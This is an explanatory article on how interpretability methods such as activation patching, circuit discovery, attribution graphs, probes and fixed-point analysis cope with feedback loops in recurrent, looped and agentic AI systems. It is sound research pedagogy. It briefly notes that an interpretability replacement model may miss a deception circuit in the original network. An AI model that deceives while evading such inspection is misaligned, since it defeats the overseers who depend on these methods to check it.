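# Interpreting feedback loops in recurrent and agentic AI systems

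## What a feedback loop is in an AI system

A feedback loop in an AI system feeds something the system has produced back into its later computation. Such loops are as old as neural network theory. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts distinguished networks with "circles" from networks without them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on recurrent networks, they stressed that circles allow a network to hold a pattern of activity for later use. Current systems also have other kinds of loops. A language model outputs a word, then uses it as input for the next one. Some models pass their internal values through the same layers several times before they output anything. An agent, meaning a language model that can run programs, search the web or edit files, may change a file on Monday and open it again on Friday.

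Loops complicate interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers often change one internal value and see how the output changes. In a loop, the same quantity occurs many times, and earlier occurrences help produce later ones. The result therefore depends on which occurrence they change and whether they repeat the change on later passes. Causal modelling provides the terms for stating this dependence exactly.

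### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives the rule by which other variables, and sometimes random noise from outside the model, produce the variable on its left-hand side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
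- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the flame and the meat's doneness each range from 0 to 3, and the remaining inputs are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a value or rule that the experimenter chooses, and is usually written do(X = x). On the grill, someone might carry out do(Flame = 1) by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. The equation for the flame then no longer applies, the meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3 because the flame does not affect the gas in the model. This is also why setting a variable differs from observing it. A cook who sees a low flame has some reason to think that the knob is low, but one who has set the flame by hand has learned nothing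 about the knob.

Neural networks fit this scheme well. Their variables are the numbers inside the network, their equations are the arithmetic that produces those numbers, and a researcher can read and overwrite each number exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of interpretability on causal models. It distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a value, from soft interventions, which replace the rule that computes it. Setting a number to 3 is a hard intervention, while adding 1 to whatever the network computes is a soft one, since the result still varies with the input.

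Any such model has a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph is acyclic if no path of arrows returns to its starting point. The grill's graph is acyclic, so anyone who knows the outside settings can solve the equations in order and get exactly one value for each variable. If a graph has a cycle, no such order exists, and the equations have to be solved simultaneously. They may have one solution, several or none.

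### The forward pass and the hidden state

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. One trip through the stack is a forward pass, and the vector at any point in the stack is a hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer uses attention to mix information from earlier positions in the text into the current one, then uses a small network to transform each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one.

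A single forward pass of an ordinary transformer contains no loop. Each hidden state depends only on the layer below, at its own position or earlier ones, so in a model with L layers information can travel at most L steps, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out. To compute for longer, the model has to output a token and read it back as input. Generating T tokens therefore takes T forward passes in a row, linked by the tokens.

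*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two routes by which one position influences later ones. Attention carries information upward, from a lower layer at one position to a higher layer at a later position. Only the chosen token carries information downward, from the top layer back to the bottom. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state typically consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Much of the research on looped models aims to send more information down this second route.

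### What the loop carries back

The oldest kind of loop carries a hidden state forward in time. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and computes each new hidden state from the current element and the previous hidden state. Elman's 1990 version copies the hidden state into extra input units for the next step, while Jordan's 1986 version copies the output. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also counts networks as recurrent if they repeatedly process one still image instead of a sequence.

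A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. The loop runs through the depth of the network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call each application of a layer a virtual layer, so a model with 2 layers repeated 8 times has 16 virtual layers. Many of these models also supply the original input again at every pass, which is called input injection.

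In other models, the hidden vector at the end of one forward pass becomes the input to the next, in place of a token. The best-known example is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) gives recursive definitions that make Coconut easy to compare with related designs. Its looped transformer recomputes the hidden states of the whole sequence at every pass, while its version of Coconut keeps the prompt fixed and produces one more hidden state per step.

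In written reasoning, or chain of thought, the feedback loop runs through tokens. Xu and Sato define f(k) as the text after k steps and f(k+1) as the same text with one more token at the end. The model computes that token from all of f(k). Earlier text doesn't change, so a token from step 3 is still available at step 300. Sampling adds randomness, since the model may draw a different token from the same probabilities, and all the text after it may then differ. In a structural causal model, this random draw is the noise term in the token's equation.

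Agents add a loop that runs partly outside the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines them as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", LLM being the abbreviation for large language model. The result of each tool call enters the context, the text on which the model bases its next step. An agent may also keep notes in a file and load them again much later, and when the context fills up, the model may write a summary that takes the place of the full history. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the memory part of this into two equations, which in slightly shortened form are:

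- action(t) = π(input(t), what the agent retrieves from memory(t), goals(t))
- memory(t+1) = U(memory(t), input(t), action(t), feedback(t))

The function π is the agent's policy, usually a language model with a prompt, and U is the procedure that updates the memory. Each equation uses the result of the other, so, as Du remarks, one bad entry can contaminate the memory for many steps. The loop is also hard to interpret because, although researchers with access to a network's weights know its equations completely, nobody has equations for the websites, colleagues and other programs that supply the feedback.

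These loops often occur together. When an agent reasons in writing between tool calls, the token loop runs inside the environment loop. If the agent's model is a looped transformer, a third loop runs within the computation of each token.

### Unrolling

A compact diagram of a recurrent network has an arrow from the hidden state back to itself. Unrolling the network means drawing each pass through the loop as a separate node, h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on, with an arrow from each to the next. Because every arrow points forward, the unrolled graph has no cycle.

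This works for every computation that a machine has carried out. A step can use only values that already exist when it starts, so every arrow runs from an earlier event to a later one, and no path can return to where it began. Statisticians who study time series rely on the same fact. *Using Time Structure to Estimate Causal Effects* (2025) notes that a graph with one node for each variable at each time can contain a cycle only if some variables affect each other within the same time step. In a computer, dividing time into finer steps removes these cycles. The argument also covers agents, because writing a file and opening it later are separate events.

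The unrolled graph grows with the length of the run, and *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, calls the full graph intractable for all but very short series. If the model determines when to stop, the graphs for two runs on the same question may have different numbers of nodes. The copies all use the same weights, so editing a weight changes every pass, while editing h(2) changes only that value and whatever follows from it.

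### A worked example

The smallest useful loop has one number as its state:

h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x, with x = 1 and h(0) = 0.

On each pass, the loop halves the old state and adds the input. The table shows the first four states and the value they approach, without intervention and with two different interventions.

| | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) | h(4) | tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
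| Add 1 to h(1) only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add 1 after every update | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

Adding 1 to h(1) is a one-time intervention, which changes the variable at a single pass. The loop halves the disturbance at each later pass, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, so h(4) changes by 0.125. Adding 1 after every update is a sustained intervention, which changes the variable at every pass from some point on. In that case, h(4) changes by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875, fifteen times as much. A researcher could describe either experiment as a test of what h does. The gap between their results widens in longer runs, because the one-time effect shrinks towards 0 while the sustained effect approaches 2.

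The value 2 in the first row is a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The second row stays constant because the intervention happens to set the state to exactly 2. Without an intervention, the distance to the fixed point halves with every pass. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proves more generally that, for looped language models that meet its assumptions, the distance remaining after T passes is at most L^T times the initial distance. In this example, L is 0.5.

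In a real network, the state is a vector, and a matrix A takes the place of the number 0.5. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks a vector whose direction it doesn't change, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. Small disturbances die out if the spectral radius is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) describes one pass of a looped transformer as h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e plus a nonlinear remainder, where e is the encoded input. Without the remainder, this has the same form as the earlier example, with B e in place of x. In the paper's training runs, the models whose spectral radius reached 1 or more diverged.

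The choice of 0.5 is realistic, because Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 in three language models that other researchers had converted into looped models. These figures describe only the matrix A, not attention or the other nonlinear parts, so you can't tell from them alone whether the whole loop converges.

The loop's final state depends on its input because x is supplied at every pass, which makes the fixed point 2x. Suppose the loop instead received its input only once, as the starting value h(0), and then ran on h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t). Starting values of 1 and 100 would both decay to 0, so the final state would not depend on the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) derives the same result for looped networks with a spectral radius below 1 and no repeated input.

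### How cycles return

Even if every run is acyclic, its graph can contain a cycle when several steps are merged into one variable. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with aspirin and headaches (a DAG is a directed acyclic graph). A headache at noon leads someone to take aspirin at one o'clock, and the aspirin relieves the headache at two. The graph has no cycle when each variable has a time, but it has one when the only variables are "aspirin" and "headache". The paper concludes that a causal cycle between two variables requires at least one of them to cover several points in time.

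The same happens with algorithms. Geiger and colleagues use the example of bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Its causal graph is acyclic when each step is modelled separately. They then merge all the values that each position in the list takes during the run into a single variable. These variables depend on one another in a cycle, and the sorted list is the equilibrium. In their account, this kind of merging generally creates cycles even when the original model had none.

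Explanations of AI systems often merge steps, usually for good reason, because a graph with one node for every number in a long agent run would be too large to understand. "The plan" may stand for a text that the agent wrote at step 1 and revised at steps 12 and 30. "The agent's belief" may stand for a memory that changes after every observation. Du compares a memory variable to a belief state, but gives it a time index. Without the index, the plan causes the actions and the actions change the plan. An instruction such as do(plan = p) then has at least two readings. A researcher could rewrite the plan once and let the agent revise it, or restore the rewritten plan after every step. In the small loop above, the result was 0.125 under one reading and 1.875 under the other.

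## Where interpretability methods assume there are no cycles

Researchers developed most current interpretability methods on transformers that predict one token in one forward pass. That computation has no loops, so few researchers had to check whether their methods would still work with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, as a subgraph of the acyclic graph of one fixed computation. The definition therefore excludes cycles. The graph's nodes are components, such as attention heads, or features, which are patterns in the network's internal values (its activations) that stand for a concept. The edges show which nodes receive each node's output.

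A method can fail on a loop for several reasons, because this picture combines four assumptions:

- **No cycles:** the graph is acyclic, so there is an order in which to compute the variables.
- **One forward pass:** the researcher edits a value and measures the effect within the same trip through the layers.
- **One role per component:** a single node, score or label describes a component wherever it occurs.
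- **Fixed input:** the text or data that the model reads stays the same when the researcher edits its internal values.

When an ordinary transformer predicts one token, only the third assumption is in doubt, since an attention head may do different things at different words. Different kinds of loops break different combinations of the four assumptions. A looped transformer with a fixed number of passes keeps the same input but uses every component several times. An agent's actions also change what it reads next.

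### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run by the value it had in another, to test what it causes. The usual experiment takes three forward passes, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains. A prompt from Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, makes a good example:

1. Run the model on a clean input, "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and note the probabilities of valid and invalid endings.
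2. Run it on a corrupted input, the same sentence with 1701, and record the activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but give one component the activation it had in the corrupted run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.

The component's score is the difference in some measure between the first and third runs. Here the measure is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. A large score is evidence that the component carries information about the starting year. Some researchers insert zero or an average activation instead of a value from a second run.

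Geiger and colleagues call the same operation an interchange intervention. Their definition of a causal model permits cycles, because the equation for a variable may use the values of all variables, including its own. Some of their abstractions, such as the merged bubble sort, contain cycles. But they define interchange interventions for models with input and output variables, which they take to be acyclic.

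The restriction to acyclic models matters when the researcher copies a value. An interchange intervention solves the equations for the second input, reads off the value of the chosen variable, and fixes the variable at that value in a run on the first input. An acyclic model always supplies exactly one such value, but the cyclic equation h = h² has two solutions, 0 and 1, and h = h + 1 has none. In both cyclic cases the intervention is not well defined, because h has no unique value to copy.

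Later theoretical work has kept the restriction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) explicitly considers only acyclic models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) represents every algorithm as an acyclic graph and leaves cyclic models to future work.

Sutter and colleagues also found a weakness that does not depend on cycles. To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then check whether interventions on both have the same effect. They prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. With such maps, even language models with random weights passed 100% of the tests on a task that involves identifying which of two people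 in a sentence receives something. The proof uses a separate map for each layer, which on an unrolled loop would allow a separate map for each pass, even though every pass uses the same weights. A match would then be weak evidence that the loop implements the algorithm, unless researchers required the maps to be simple or the same for every pass.

Patching also has practical limits. *IBCircuit* (2026) criticizes patching for treating components as independent and for often inserting activations that the network would be unlikely to produce. In a loop, an implausible activation also affects the input to the next pass. Barez and colleagues describe another problem with mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each activation to a few of many small networks. A patch in one layer may change the routing in later layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched value from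 the effect of the new routing.

Steering is a related method that already runs across many passes. A researcher averages the difference in activations between examples of a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, then adds the resulting vector to the model's hidden state. In the recipe from Barez and colleagues, the researcher adds it at every step of generation, whereas a patch at a single token is applied only once. Sustained and one-time interventions can give very different results for the same direction in the same layer, as they did in the small numerical loop of the previous section.

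### Path patching and causal scrubbing

Path patching tests a connection between components instead of a whole component. Geiger and colleagues describe it with a sender, a receiver and, optionally, some components that stay frozen:

1. Run the model on the first input, but give the sender the value it has on a second input and hold the frozen components at their original values. Record the value that the receiver takes.
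2. Run the model on the first input again, with the sender back to normal and the receiver fixed at the recorded value.
3. Measure the change in the output.

The first step requires the sender to come before the receiver, but in a loop each may come before the other. Suppose component a feeds component b, and b feeds a on the next pass. Over two passes, the connection from a to b occurs twice. Patching the first occurrence also changes what travels along the second, because b's first value helps produce a's second value. The researcher can freeze a's second value to measure the first connection alone, or let it change to include the feedback, and "the effect of a on b" could refer to either measurement.

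Causal scrubbing, which dates from 2022, tests a complete hypothesis about how a network works. The hypothesis consists of a simple causal model and an assignment of the network's components to its variables. Suppose it holds that one component only registers whether two shapes are equal. Whatever feeds that component on the input (square, square) should then be interchangeable with what feeds it on (triangle, triangle). The procedure makes all such swaps at once:

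1. Start at the output and look at the components that feed it.
2. For each component that shouldn't matter according to the hypothesis, draw a random input and take the component's value from there.
3. For the components that should matter, draw an input that is equivalent according to the hypothesis, and take their values from there.
4. Treat each of these components in the same way, working backwards until the procedure reaches the network's inputs.
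5. Compute the output from all the swapped values and measure how much of the original performance remains.

The fourth step is recursive and stops only at the inputs. On a cycle, it would return to the component where it started and never finish. Unrolling the cycle lets it stop at the first pass, but the work can grow quickly. If every node has two parents, each step back doubles the number of values to compute.

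Even without loops, a good causal scrubbing result doesn't establish that interventions on the simple causal model correspond to interventions on the network. Geiger and colleagues point out that the method uses the causal model only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it.

### Automated circuit discovery

Automatic circuit discovery, or ACDC, searches for a circuit without a prior hypothesis. It dates from 2023 and works backwards from the output in reverse topological order, reaching a node only after all the nodes that it feeds:

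1. Replace what travels along one edge into the current node by its value from a corrupted run.
2. Delete the edge if the chosen measure changes by less than a set threshold, and keep it otherwise.
3. Continue with the edges that feed the ones it has kept.

ACDC needs a topological order, which a graph with a cycle doesn't have, so it can only run on the unrolled graph. This takes much more compute. Barez and colleagues note that ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each edge it tests. Unrolling a loop that runs T times gives about T times as many edges, and each test takes T times as much compute, so the total grows roughly with T². A loop that runs four times needs about 16 times as much compute as one that runs once. The result also depends on the threshold and on the order in which the search deletes edges.

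Edge attribution patching (2024) needs much less compute because it estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that activation. The estimate treats effects as linear, so it can miss interactions between edges. Newer versions are more accurate, and one from 2026 finds circuits for single prompts instead of whole tasks.

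These automatic methods commonly add up an edge's scores over all the words in a prompt. Haklay and colleagues show two ways this goes wrong. If an edge has a strong positive effect at one word and strong negative effects at others, the sum may be near zero, so the search discards an important edge. An edge with weak effects at many words may also outrank one with a strong effect at a single word.

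To measure these errors, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with and without each error. The top 1% of edges differed between the two rankings by 17.1% for cancellation and 17.5% for overestimation. Rankings made the same way on different subsets of the data differed by less than 4%. Their own method scores each position separately, and on the task about years it matched the model's behaviour about as well with far fewer edges.

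The experiment concerned positions in a text, but the same arithmetic applies to passes through a loop. A component with an effect of +5 on the first pass and −5 on the second would get a total of 0. Loops can also vary in their number of passes. Haklay and colleagues faced a similar problem with prompts of different lengths, and solved it by grouping words by function, for instance treating "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another as the subject. For loops, researchers would have to decide which passes of a five-pass run correspond to which passes of a nine-pass run.

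Once a search has found a circuit, the researcher tests whether it is sufficient. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) formalises the usual test, which runs the circuit while holding every component outside it at constant activations. In a loop, the researcher could hold these components at the same values on every pass or at the values recorded on each pass. Either way, they stop responding to the circuit, which removes any feedback through them. A circuit may therefore fail the test because it depends on that feedback, or pass because feedback that would have disrupted it is missing. Barez and colleagues estimate that even in ordinary networks, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

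### Attribution graphs

ACDC returns a graph of attention heads and layers, most of which have no obvious meaning. Circuit Tracer, from 2025, draws a graph of features instead, and does so for a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the small networks inside the transformer's layers. It represents their work with features, few of which are active at once. A feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
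2. Run the prompt, and freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the hidden states.
3. For each pair of active features, multiply the earlier one's strength by its direct influence on the later one, as the frozen model transmits it.
4. Remove weak nodes and edges until a person can read the graph.

The first step relies on the order of the layers. In a looped transformer, the top layer on the first pass runs before the bottom layer on the second, so a higher layer does not always run later. Numbering the virtual layers would restore the order but make the transcoder much larger, because each layer's features need a separate set of output weights for every layer they can write to. A model with 48 layers needs 1,176 such sets, and 48 layers run four times need 18,528. Training a transcoder for an ordinary model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of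 processor time. Reusing the weights at every pass would avoid most of the added size and training time, but it assumes that a feature has the same effect on each pass.

Freezing the attention patterns is a second obstacle. Each edge can then show one feature's direct influence on another, but the graph leaves out how the features affect attention. In a real loop, a change on the first pass can alter the attention patterns on the second.

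Barez and colleagues also stress that the graph describes a replacement model that only approximates the original, and that two networks can produce the same output in different ways. The original may therefore contain a deception circuit even if researchers find none in the replacement.

### Gradient and Shapley attribution

Gradient attribution scores inputs or internal values by how strongly the output responds to them. A widely used version, integrated gradients (2017), has three steps:

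1. Choose a baseline for the values, often zero.
2. Move the values in small steps from the baseline to their actual levels, computing the gradient of the output at each step.
3. Average each value's gradients and multiply by the distance that the value moved.

If the output is a × b, with a = 2, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, a and b each get a score of 3. The scores always add up to the full change in the output, which here is 6. Geiger and colleagues use this property to connect the method to patching. If the baseline for a layer is its activation on a second input, the scores for that layer add up to the effect of an interchange intervention. When a researcher applies the method to internal values this way, the model's input stays fixed while those values change.

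Gradient software works backwards through the operations that produced the output, which always have a definite order once the run is finished. The difficulty with a loop is deciding which effect the gradient measures. In the loop h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x, the gradient of h(4) with respect to h(1) is 0.125, the effect of a one-time change. The gradient with respect to x, which enters at every pass, is 1.875, the effect of a sustained change. If the loop runs through sampled tokens, the ordinary gradient stops there, because the choice of a token cannot change by a small amount.

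Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. A researcher switches features from a baseline to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. For a × b, in either order, the first switch changes nothing and the second adds 6, so each feature again gets 3. These orders are unrelated to the order of computation. The method needs only a function from features to an output, so the computation graph can have any structure, including cycles.

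Dividing credit among features becomes a problem when they are successive states of a loop. Suppose a researcher wants to divide the credit for h(4) among h(1), h(2) and h(3), and sets each of them to its actual value or to zero. Since h(4) = 0.5 h(3) + 1, only h(3) affects the result, so it gets all the credit, 0.875, while h(1) and h(2) get none, even though they produced h(3).

### Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders

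Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders read activations without changing them, so they work on any computational graph. But when the graph has a loop, researchers have to decide which passes to group together.

To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from one layer on labelled inputs, trains a simple classifier to predict the labels, and tests it on new inputs. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains the information, though the model may not use it. A probe trained on all passes through the loop together can miss information that is encoded differently on each pass. A probe trained only on the second pass may fail on the seventh even though the information is still there.

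A lens translates an intermediate hidden state into words. The logit lens (2020) multiplies the hidden state from some layer by the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer, which gives a score for every token. This works only if the earlier layer stores information in roughly the same format as the last one. The tuned lens first applies a correction to each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps of a computation more than the logit lens does. That is a serious drawback for loops, where researchers often want to see those steps. The Jacobian lens (2026) instead uses a hidden state's average influence on later outputs.

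A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features for one layer. Its encoder turns each activation into a combination of a few features, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features. As Geiger and colleagues note, the error is never zero in practice. It doesn't affect the model when researchers only read the features, but if they put the rebuilt activation back into a loop, the error becomes part of the next pass's input. Researchers also have to choose between one dictionary for all passes, which treats a feature as the same thing in every pass, and a separate dictionary for each pass. Separate dictionaries may be hard to compare, since autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different features.

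### What unrolling restores

Unrolling completely restores the first assumption, as long as the researcher keeps the passes separate. ACDC can then process the nodes in order, and causal scrubbing can stop when it reaches the inputs.

Unrolling a loop only partly restores the assumption of a single forward pass. A loop with a fixed number of passes unrolls into one long forward pass, so a researcher can patch the second pass and measure the result after the last. But a patch may change when the model stops or which token it samples. The patched run then has a different graph from the recorded run, and some of its activations have no counterpart there to copy from. Barez and colleagues still list tracing causal effects across state updates as an open question for recurrent language models.

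Unrolling gives each copy of a component its own node, but it doesn't show whether the copies do the same thing. Even one layer in a single pass may have more than one role. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and used interchange interventions to test what each layer represents. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the model had added them all. In between, no hypothesis about a partial sum fitted fully. They conclude that a layer can represent different quantities for different inputs, so they combine several causal models, with the input determining which one applies. Researchers studying a loop would need to allow for differences between passes as well as between inputs.

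When a loop runs through the outside world, unrolling it doesn't make the input fixed. Suppose an internal value h equals 1, a tool returns 2h, and the model's answer is h plus the tool's result, which is 3. A researcher now changes h to 2. If the tool's old result stays in place, the answer rises by 1 to 4, which is the direct effect of the change. If the tool runs again, the answer rises by 3 to 6, which is the total effect. The unrolled graph shows that the tool's result depends on h, but the researcher still has to decide whether to keep the old result or let it change.

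The table shows what each method needs in its usual form, before any adaptation to loops.

| Method | No cycles | One forward pass | One role per component | Fixed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Yes, so that there is one value to copy | Usually | Only if one patch covers all positions or passes | Yes |
| Path patching | Yes, the sender must come before the receiver | Usually | Only if one patch covers all copies of an edge | Yes |
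| Causal scrubbing | Yes, the recursion must end at the inputs | Usually | Yes, each node stands for at most one variable | No, but the researcher must control the inputs |
| ACDC | Yes, for the reverse topological order | Usually | Yes, in versions that pool positions | Yes |
| Edge attribution patching | Yes, for the backward pass | Usually | Yes, in versions that pool positions | Yes |
| Circuit Tracer | Yes, features write only to their own and later layers | Yes | Yes, a feature has one meaning at all positions | Yes, with frozen attention |
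| Integrated gradients | Yes, for the backward pass | No | Only if one score covers all passes | Yes, when scoring internal values |
| Shapley attribution | No | No | Only if one score covers all passes | Yes, apart from the features it switches |
| Probes | No | No | If one probe serves several passes | No |
| Logit and tuned lenses | No | No | If one translation serves several passes | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | No | If one dictionary serves several passes | No, for reading only |

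## Recurrent networks that process a sequence step by step

The loop in a recurrent network has the form h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where h is the hidden state and x is the input. Neuroscientists train such networks as models of brain circuits, and many of the methods for interpreting them come from neuroscience. One approach is to analyze the update rule F to find where it moves the state. The other is to unroll the network and change values at chosen time steps.

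### Fixed points and their eigenvalues

In *Opening the black box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak proposed looking for states that the network hardly changes, and then studying its behaviour nearby. The search holds the input x constant and minimises the following quantity, in the notation of *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026):

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

At a fixed point, q is zero. Where q is small but not zero, the state moves slowly, and these slow points are often just as informative. Near either kind of point, the researcher approximates F using its Jacobian J, a matrix that shows how a small change in each element of the state affects each element of the next state. A small displacement d from a fixed point becomes J^n d after n steps, so the eigenvalues of J show what information the network loses and what it keeps. Over ten steps, a displacement of 1 shrinks to 0.001 in a direction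 with eigenvalue 0.5, shrinks only to 0.90 with eigenvalue 0.99, and grows to 6.2 with eigenvalue 1.2.

A network can store one bit with two stable fixed points and an unstable one between them. An input pulse flips the bit by pushing the state across the boundary between the stable points, and the state then settles at the other one. Storing three bits this way takes eight stable points, one for each combination. Sussillo and Barak examined the fixed and slow points of a three-bit memory, a sine wave generator and a network that averages two successive inputs, and could infer the mechanism of all three from these points.

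A network can store a continuous quantity, such as the evidence for a decision, along a line of fixed points. Along the line the eigenvalue is close to 1, so the state stays where the last input left it. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* describes networks that judge whether one thing causes another along a line from "false" to "true". The lasting effect of an observation w is approximately r (ℓᵀ J_in w), where J_in is the Jacobian with respect to the input, and r and ℓ are the right and left eigenvectors for the eigenvalue near 1. The number in brackets gives the distance the judgement moves, and r gives the direction.

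Networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*. The arrangement is therefore a better candidate for a general explanation than any list of weights.

A stable fixed point, however, may not be a result of training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) analyses the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over many internal steps, called ticks. All its fixed points had a spectral radius below 1, but so did those of an untrained copy, whose median was 0.05. The fixed point also moved from tick to tick, and the network's state followed one tick behind, so the network was never at the fixed point being analysed.

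The same network shows why the spectral radius can mislead over short runs. Its Jacobians could enlarge a disturbance in one step even though it would eventually die out. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long. If the matrix is applied repeatedly, the vector takes ten steps to shrink below a tenth of its original length. An experimenter who measures the effect of a one-time intervention after one step would get a very different result from one who measures it after ten.

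*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports networks that hold discrete memories without stable fixed points. On a decision task that usually produces lines of fixed points, one network had only unstable, oscillatory fixed points and did not appear to use them directly to store the evidence. Researchers who find fixed points therefore still have to check that the network's state goes near them during the task.

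### Interventions in a time window

The simplest causal test is to remove part of the hidden state at every time step and let the network continue. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies this test to a task in which the context determines whether the network should judge motion or colour. Linear regression found one direction in the hidden state for each task variable. Removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the network did not need the direction from which the variable could be decoded.

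Ablating a component throughout a run can't show when it matters. Suppose one neuron opens a gate at step 2 so that the network can store an input, and other neurons hold the input until step 10. Silencing either the gate neuron or the storage neurons for the whole run destroys the memory. Silencing each group only from step 5 to step 8 distinguishes them, because the input is already stored by then and only the storage neurons are still needed.

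*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds circuits by combining such windowed ablations with Jacobians. It computes the Jacobians at the states the network passes through instead of at fixed points. The product J(5) J(4) J(3) gives the effect of a small change at step 3 on the state at step 6. The Jacobians can differ at every step although the weights stay the same, because a neuron that is inactive at a given step passes nothing on. The ablations test large changes, for which the Jacobians' linear approximation may fail.

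On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the circuits with high precision and was more robust than selecting neurons by correlation. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* describes the same combination of techniques in more detail. In one test, a bump of activity on a ring of neurons marked a position, and the method found the circuits that keep the bump still, move it smoothly and make it jump. In another test, the network had to infer the hidden state of a random process, and the discovered circuit decoded that state as well as the whole network did.

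The method showed its clearest advantage over static analysis in a memory task where a context signal controlled the updates. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reorganised itself. Averaging over the whole run would have hidden this difference in timing. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* also applies the method to networks with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's data on visual behaviour. In these networks, the timing of VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cells, appeared to drive the response to unexpected images. The interventions establish this only for the artificial network, and it remains a hypothesis for the brain.

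### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that runs three recurrent layers three times before each move. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for each step, and did not build in a planning algorithm.

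They then trained a linear probe to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To find out whether the network used this information, they changed the hidden state by the smallest amount that raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level α:

h′ = h + p max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

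Here p is the probe's weight vector. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The agent followed the edited direction in 49.3% of cases. The network tended not to follow edits that would trap a box, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5%. A probe for the agent's own movements was also reasonably accurate, but edits based on it succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the second measure, so a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether edits based on it would change the agent's behavior.

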